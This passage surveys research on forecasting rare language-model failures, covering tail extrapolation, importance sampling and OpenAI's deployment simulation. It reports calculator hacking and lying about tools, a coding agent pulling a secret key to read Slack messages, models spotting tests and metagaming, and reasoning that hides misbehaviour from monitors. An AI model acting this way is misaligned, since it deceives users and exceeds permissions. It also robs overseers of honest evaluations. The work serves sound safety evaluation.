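| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, so even the better method is rough. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. In most cases, though, the forecast and the true risk were both tiny, and the average gap was below two percentage points.

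The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, while the log-normal fit underestimated it in 72%. Larger tests improved the line's forecasts but hardly improved the log-normal ones, and they made the log-normal forecasts of behaviour frequency worse. Most of the extra inputs are harmless, and a curve that fits them well can still be far off for the riskiest inputs.

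In most of these experiments, the researchers estimated p by choosing one harmful sentence per question and reading off the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. This takes a single computation but misses every other wording. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 or 500 replies to each prompt and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts' average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, against 0.47 for assuming that the worst input in the test would also be the worst in real use. This was an easier task, because the probabilities were higher and the forecasts went no further than 10,000 prompts.

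Another set of experiments is closer to the problem of many deployments, because the researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, each of which turns the same model into a different assistant, such as one for sales or medicine. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 107 two-option questions about matters such as accepting a temporary shutdown, and measured how likely each system prompt made it to choose the bad option. The forecasts had an average error of 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When no system prompt in the test had made the bad option more than 50% likely, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28. Answers to two-option questions may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

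A rough forecast can still help with decisions. In 223 comparisons, the researchers used it to choose between searching for failures with many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. They chose the better option 63% of the time, against 54% for always choosing whichever option was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose the better one 79% of the time.

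None of the experiments came close to the billions of requests that popular models handle. Extending the line from 1,000 test inputs to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice as many as the researchers checked.

### Where the forecasts go wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, break down the error of this forecast mathematically. The forecast of the highest score minus the actual highest score is approximately

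T + C − G.

T, the rank term, is noise from the small number of test inputs. It behaves the same way for every model, apart from its scale. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the top 1 in 1,000, but the worst input in a random test is on average somewhat rarer than that. This makes the forecast too high on average when the line uses ten scores. If real use is ten times as large as the test, the average excess is about the same as if the evaluator had forecast for 2.2 times the actual number of inputs. In the worked example, a true value of 0.6% at 10,000 inputs would become a forecast of about 0.9%.

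C, the curvature term, is the error from fitting a straight line to scores that follow a curve. The forecast is too high if the scores level off at the extreme end, for example because they approach a maximum, and too low if they rise faster than the line.

G, the occupancy term, arises when real use contains a rare, dangerous kind of input that happens to be missing from the test. The test scores then come only from ordinary inputs, so the forecast is too low.

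An earlier version of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* described over-prediction as typical. Tests on real prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, have found both over-prediction and under-prediction. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 in simulated use, the average forecast was too high for four of five measures, which included the length and toxicity of replies.

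The forecasts were too low when Schwarzer and Niekum used only 44 test prompts, drawn from those that WildChat marks as toxic. They measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, for eleven models from two developers. For every model, the worst-case probability was higher than forecast for at least some sizes of simulated use. At the size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the actual probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

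Ten of 44 prompts are almost a quarter of the test, so the line depends largely on fairly ordinary inputs. The result is a good reason for caution about very small tests, but it is weaker evidence about a test with thousands of prompts.

### Training a model to fail predictably

If common inputs give no information about rare ones, no forecaster can do well from the common inputs alone. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a large set that represents real use. They use results on the small set to forecast results on the large one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

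A model could also become more predictable by failing more often. In one trial without a safeguard against this, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks the part of each adjustment that would raise an input's risk.

The researchers tested this in a game in which a small language model must keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract it, and 0.32% were much stronger attacks. A test of 44 prompts therefore usually had none of the stronger attacks, while a set of 891 usually had at least one. The training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error shrank almost eightfold. Ordinary safety training, which lowers the risk of each prompt, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. In a second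 experiment, with a program that learned to cross a grid and avoid traps, the two kinds of training did about equally well (factors of 14 and 15).

In the first attempt on real toxic prompts, the models ended up answering most ordinary prompts with asterisks. The researchers had added a penalty to preserve normal behaviour, but it applied to the start of the model's hidden reasoning instead of the start of its reply. A gentler version, with the penalty in the right place, kept 79 of 80 ordinary replies normal. It reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by a little under half. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 held-out sets of prompts.

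In the password game, the risk score covered only the first word of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked this with 8,064 longer replies per model from a larger version of the game. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none.

The technique needs a set of inputs as large as the real use it simulates, at least during training. A developer that already has such a set could run the model on it directly. The technique makes more sense for a company that will later need many forecasts from small tests, for example one per customer. Schwarzer and Niekum trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on inputs they had designed to contain a rare danger.

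### Measuring very small probabilities

All of these forecasts start from elicitation probabilities, which can take many samples to measure. In the worked example, the tenth-worst input fails once in 10,000 replies. Sampling 10,000 replies to each of 1,000 inputs would take ten million replies, more than the million uses being forecast, and would still produce only one failure on the tenth-worst input on average.

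Importance sampling reduces the cost. The evaluator builds a second version of the model that misbehaves much more often, samples replies from it, and corrects for the difference. If x₁, …, xₖ are the sampled replies and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

(1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/R(xᵢ),

where P and R are the probabilities that the original and the altered model give to the reply. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 0.01% in the original model and 50% in the altered one. About 500 of 1,000 samples are then harmful, each counts as 0.0002 of a failure, and the estimate comes out at 0.01%.

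Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the altered model less likely to refuse by adding a fixed pattern to the original's internal activity. They tune this change to keep the altered model as close as possible to the original. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and about 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities near 0.01%.

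To test how much ordinary evaluations miss, they also gave five safety-trained models 313 openly harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safeguards. A version of Llama 3.1 gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests when it replied to each once, always choosing its most likely words. After 10,000 random replies per request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, a difference the single-reply test didn't show.

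Part of this increase may come from errors by the model that judged the replies. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would have at least one such error after 10,000 replies each. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges are fallible. Their method requires access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial systems. They also tested only short exchanges with models that don't reason before they answer.

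*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need an altered model. The researchers start many replies at once and pause them at intervals. At each pause they copy the partial replies that seem to be heading towards the harmful behaviour, drop some of the others, and adjust how much each remaining reply counts so that the estimate stays correct on average. In tests on Llama 3.1 with three types of harmful request, the error relative to plain sampling was 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues.

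Liu and colleagues' method is also more accurate when the definition of harm changes. An altered model produces the kind of harm its designers had in mind, so its samples are a poor guide to other kinds. When the researchers widened the definition after sampling, the older method's error rose from 3% to 58%, while the error of the best versions of the new method stayed below 4%. Estimates still vary a lot between runs. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, their standard deviation was larger than the probability itself.

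An estimate of zero is especially dangerous because it can look as if there is no risk. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied behaviour triggered by fewer than one input in 100,000. Searches for such inputs often found none, giving an estimate of zero. The researchers propose a way to grade estimation methods that still works with zeros and lets the evaluator decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. In small test models, their method usually did best when the two errors mattered about equally. An older method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were treated as much worse, as they would be for a catastrophic failure.

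### When real inputs differ from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test inputs and real inputs come from the same source and differ only in number. They suggest drawing test inputs from past use or a small trial release, and some developers already replay past conversations with new models. But users find new uses for a model as it improves, and attackers change their requests once they see what it refuses.

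Small differences in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a request about spreading prejudice, the estimated chance for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. The highest of 25 estimates will often be too high, but when the researchers sampled replies to the riskiest rewordings, they found harmful ones about as quickly as predicted. A test with one wording per request would have missed most of this risk.

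They then used 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the worst cases among the other 70%. But the random split probably put rewordings of the same request on both sides, which makes this easier than predicting the risk from entirely new requests.

A forecast can fail even when the test inputs look similar to the real ones. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases. In their construction, the real inputs match the test inputs except for a share of 2 in n, where n is the number of uses, and that share can be arbitrarily dangerous. In a million uses, two inputs would make the forecast useless, and comparing averages would not reveal them. When the researchers tested the password game with only the mildest type of prompt and simulated its use with the other types, the squared error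 rose by a factor of 4.5.

They also prove a result that lets evaluators add a safety margin. Suppose that high-risk inputs are at most ρ times as common in real use as in the test, whatever level of risk counts as high. The evaluator can then forecast for ρ × n inputs instead of n. In the worked example, an evaluator who expected up to ten times as many high-risk inputs would prepare for 5% at 100,000 uses instead of 2%. However, someone has to choose ρ, and no value is large enough if real use contains a kind of danger that the test could never include.

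A developer can also keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release and refit the line, as Jones and colleagues suggest. These measurements use real inputs, but the model is already in use by then.

### Failures that share a trigger

These forecasts can distinguish between models with the same average score. For example, model A might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on every input, while model B always fails on one input in 100,000 and never on the others.

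| In a million uses | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 |
| Aggregate risk | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Worst-query risk | 0.001% | 100% |
| Share of inputs that fail more than half the time | none | 1 in 100,000 |

Only the last two rows show that model B has a recurring failure, but a test of 1,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing B's trigger. If it does, every input in the test has p = 0, where the score is undefined, so there is no line to extend. The forecast works only if inputs that resemble the trigger are somewhat more likely to fail than the rest. The rewording experiment gives some reason to expect this in language models, since estimated probabilities for versions of one request ranged from almost nothing to well over 10%, with no sharp boundary between safe and unsafe. But a fault that depends on an exact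 phrase or an unusual combination of circumstances could still occur without making similar inputs more likely to fail.

The experiments with system prompts suggest how a developer could apply the method to its customers, by treating each customer's system prompt as one input and forecasting the share that regularly cause the behaviour. If the forecast is 1 in 20,000 and the model runs in 100,000 products, about five products should have the fault. All users of those five would be exposed to it, while everyone else would see a model that worked well.

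The formulas also treat every use as a new, independent input, although many people ask the same things. Suppose a million uses consist of 10,000 different questions, each asked 100 times. The forecast for the worst question in the example falls from 5% to 0.6%, because there are fewer different questions. But 100 people ask that question, so there is a 43% chance that at least one of them gets the bad reply. The expected number of failures over the million uses is about eight with or without repetition, but repetition makes the failures more likely to fall on the same question.

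The forecast doesn't identify the trigger, but the ten inputs used to fit the line are a good place to look for it, because the model came closest to failing on them. If seven of the ten mention the same medicine or use the same file format, the evaluator can write a few hundred more inputs of that kind and test them separately.

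## Replaying real conversations before release

Forecasting rare failures requires test inputs that resemble real use, which OpenAI gets by reusing real conversations. In June 2026 it published a method called deployment simulation, where a new model writes the next reply in conversations that people had with an older one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the method's forecasts with what happened after OpenAI released the models.

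### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
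4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the instructions that the graders (also AI models) use for each kind, and count. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The fifth step is the main difference from a benchmark. A forecast of 25 hateful replies per 100,000 can be checked against later events and found wrong, but a 95% benchmark pass rate cannot, because it implies nothing definite about real use.

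Because the graders stay the same, a gap between the forecast and the real rate can't come from a change in grading. But the check can't reveal errors the graders consistently make. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies of its successors, and models from one company tend to make similar errors. If the grader misses some kind of false claim, the forecast and the measured real rate will both be too low, and the forecast will still look accurate.

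The simulation regenerates only one reply per conversation and keeps the old model's earlier replies, so it can't show how a new model would steer a long conversation. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. GPT-5 has no predecessor in the data, so there are three sets of forecasts, each covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are harmful content or harmful responses to vulnerable users, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

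The sample leaves out users who don't let OpenAI use their data, conversations with attached files, business accounts, and all traffic from other companies' products that run on OpenAI's models. The simulation therefore covers only ChatGPT, and it won't reveal a fault that appears only under the instructions a bank gives its customer service chatbot.

### Predicting whether a misbehaviour will become more common

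OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, made from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. It covers nine of the 20 categories. Over the three forecasts, the real rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

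Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, but the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and rose again to 4.6. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times. But the extremism errors show a weakness of the older test, which can't detect a change when every model passes.

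Another problem with Challenging Prompts is that it consists of old failures, so a new model can do worse on it and better in general use, or the reverse. With GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe replies to the test's prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate of such replies in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

The simulation's one error among the 13 was serious. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce less forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.1, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, so neither was much better than chance.

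### Predicting the rate itself

Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. According to OpenAI, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be about 7 or 15.

A simple alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the only release whose forecasts the researchers fixed before seeing the results, this does about as well as the simulation. The correlation with GPT-5.4's real rates, calculated from the published figures, is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. Both correlations are high mainly because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For example, the models invent facts in hundreds of replies per 100,000 but give unsafe answers about self-harm in about five.

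| Flagged replies per 100,000 | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate of GPT-5.2 | Real rate of GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Total for all 20 categories | 1,222 | 1,206 | 1,444 |

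The simulation was most accurate for lying about tools, which became three times as common, almost exactly as predicted. Its predicted total for all categories was only 15% too low (some replies may count in more than one), even though its forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. Forecasts were too low in 12 categories and too high in seven, and a developer who relies on a low forecast may release a model too early.

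The researchers registered a formal test in advance. If K of N real replies are bad and the forecast rate is p, the forecast's penalty is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and the lowest average penalty wins. The simulation had a lower penalty than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. So the test gave no support to the claim that simulation is more accurate overall (p = 0.66). The formula gives more weight to common misbehaviours. The forecast for fabricated facts, which was too low by a factor of 2.5, cost the simulation more than the one for calculator hacking.

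The simulation did better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this shouldn't count as confirmation, because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the results. Both corrections made their method look worse. They had also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release and registered new forecasts in April 2026, before looking at the real rates. The forecasts they registered in March, before the release, were not significantly better than either alternative (p = 0.64 and p = 0.13).

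The researchers attribute the weak overall result partly to GPT-5.4 misbehaving about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which made a prediction of "no change" hard to beat. The simulation was closer than that prediction in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine more stable categories. The larger changes matter most for a release decision, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories they will be in.

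### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had a new fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser tool to do a calculation and behaved as if it had searched the web. This is a form of reward hacking, where a model scores well in training without doing what its developers intended. Every copy of GPT-5.1 had the same tendency, and calculator hacking had the highest rate of any dishonest behaviour in the four releases.

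When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release with older conversations, their automated audit detected the fault. The audit would therefore have found it before release, even though the conversations came from a model that didn't have it. This is limited evidence that the audit would find other faults, because this one was fairly common and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT during the period.

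Two releases later, the method badly underestimated the same fault. It forecast a sharp fall, from GPT-5.2's 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate for GPT-5.4 was 35.2.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations after the release. This gives three rates to compare:

- A, the forecast, from GPT-5.4's replies in GPT-5.2's conversations
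- B, from GPT-5.4's simulated replies in GPT-5.4's conversations
- C, the real rate

The total error, A/C, equals (A/B) × (B/C). A/B shows the effect of using old conversations, and B/C shows the effect of simulated conditions, because B and C use the same model and the same kind of conversation. The simulated conditions caused most of the error for calculator hacking and for most of the other large errors. If the simulated conditions had been perfectly realistic, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

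Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation ran the model through different software from the real product. They have since corrected this, and repeating the GPT-5.4 forecast with the corrected software would show whether they are right. Calculator hacking also depends on a tool, so a simulation can replay the right conversation and still miss the fault if the model's tools don't work as they do in ChatGPT.

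### Whether a model recognises a test

Simulation also reduces evaluation awareness. The researchers compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real conversations, simulated ones and ordinary tests, using three measures. First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test or real use. Second, a monitor checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested for good behaviour. Third, another monitor looked for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or supervise the model.

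| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions a test of behaviour | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against people's wishes) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
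| AIME (a maths competition) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The copy of GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious signs to identify tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The 5% of real conversations that it mistook for tests came largely from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with school assignments.

A model can recognise a test without acting differently. GPT-5.2's transcripts from the maths competition were almost always recognisable as tests, but the model rarely reasoned about grading while it solved the problems. In the tests for scheming and reward hacking, however, monitors judged that metagaming often influenced the model's decisions. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

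Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of risky situations when it doesn't recognise a test, but in only 0.1% when it does. An ordinary test that it always recognises would show a rate of 0.1%, while a simulation that it recognises 5% of the time would show about 1.9%. Recurring failures are especially easy to miss in a test the model always recognises, because it behaves well during the test but repeats the failure in every real deployment.

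### Simulated tools for coding agents

Conversations are easier to replay than the work of an agent, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. The files and websites the agent used will often have changed since the original task. An unreleased model that can act on live systems could also leak data or delete files during the test.

The researchers therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. They replayed about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, using GPT-5.5 as the new model. The simulator had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time and a database of past tool responses, as well as read-only access to network services.

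GPT-5.4 tested the simulation's realism by trying to tell a real run from a simulated run of the same task. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% with all of it, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. A stronger judge might still spot differences. More direct evidence that the simulation works is that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own past work, it misbehaved at rates close to the real ones.

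OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Misbehaviour counted as severe if a reasonable user would probably not have expected it and would strongly object to it. In one case, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model extracted a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The total number of flags fell, but flags for searching for passwords and keys became more common.

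There are two reasons to be cautious about the fall from 73 to 34. First, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning did so, the fall was about as large (57%). Second, the monitor reads the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour, so some of the fall could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

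The problem may grow with newer models. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in the newsletter thezvi, the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than were reported for GPT-6 Astra.

### A version that outsiders can run

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's conversations, so outsiders can't make or check these forecasts. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested the public WildChat collection instead. Its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come from people who got free access to older OpenAI models in return for agreeing to have their chats published. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting.

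The researchers had recent OpenAI models write new final replies in about 100,000 of these conversations. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average forecast from WildChat was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful, but a buyer relying on them to choose between two models would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

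The old conversations also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the rate in real use. In general, though, forecasts were much worse for the six misbehaviours most connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools. Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's reasoning. Without it, the average error for dishonest behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

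Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. The resulting ranking put models in almost the same order as one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, for the 11 models that appeared in both. One possible explanation is that ordinary conversations reveal something about behaviour in extreme situations. They also suggest that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults. If so, neither ranking provides much information about rare, severe failures.

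The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but a judge from another company would be a better check.

Since all 15 models answered the same prompts, the data could show which conversations made models from several companies fail. These shared failures matter more than the ranking to a company looking for a backup model.

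### Failures too rare for the sample

For misbehaviours that are not extremely rare, the simulation is a large improvement on a benchmark. A random test of 1,000 cases would almost certainly miss a trigger that occurs once in 50,000 uses. A simulation of 200,000 replies would include it about four times on average, and has a 98% chance of including it at least once. Nobody has to think of the trigger beforehand, because users have already supplied it.

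Someone or something still has to notice four odd replies among 200,000. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit recognises any new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times. In the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, a misbehaviour that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear 20 times on average, and the probability of it appearing fewer than ten times is only 0.5%. With ten such misbehaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The audit found nothing new, so under these assumptions GPT-5.4 probably had no new misbehaviour more common than about one in 35,000 replies. At a million uses a day, a fault at that rate could still appear about 28 times daily.

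OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure rates of known misbehaviours below one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it, but it would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which has the same purpose as the methods for forecasting beyond a small test.

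Oversampling doesn't help with triggers that no past conversation contains, such as those that come with new uses of a more capable model. OpenAI therefore treats simulation as a complement to adversarial testing. Adversarial testers can look for a catastrophic failure that has never occurred, but they can't estimate how often it will occur.

### Failures per reply and failures per person

These forecasts are all rates per reply, so they don't show whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated in particular weeks, users or conversations.

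In the study, the rate of the typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, though the opposite was true for the misbehaviours that varied most. Some of these swings may come from changes that OpenAI made to the system prompt, and others from changes in what people asked. Either kind of change would shift the failure rate for many users at once, so their failures were probably correlated. A forecast can therefore be right about the average for a release and far too low for its worst week. The researchers suggest basing forecasts on the most recent conversations, which may reduce the error but still gives a single rate.

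The concentration of harmful replies on particular people matters most when the harm builds up. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in 32 of every 100,000 replies, or about 320 in a million. Those 320 replies could be one each to 320 people or ten each to 32 people. The rate is the same either way, but the second pattern is much more worrying because this harm, like the harm from GPT-4o's flattery, builds up.

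The researchers couldn't have measured whether failures cluster in the same users. OpenAI removed everything that linked conversations to accounts, and a random sample of messages from a very large number of users rarely includes the same person twice. OpenAI could instead pick 10,000 users at random, replace their names with random codes and replay 50 messages from each. At a rate of 32 per 100,000, this would produce about 160 replies that encourage emotional reliance. If these failures were independent, only one or two people would receive more than one, so finding 30 such people would show clustering.

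The same approach would work for business customers, if they agreed to it. OpenAI could replay a few hundred conversations from each customer's product and report how many products have a failure rate far above the average, without naming them.

Rerunning the flagged conversations several times would show which failures recur, as with agents' tasks. In a simulation of 200,000 replies with GPT-5.4's forecast rates, graders would flag up to about 2,400. Regenerating each flagged reply 20 times would take 49,000 more replies, about a quarter of the original number.
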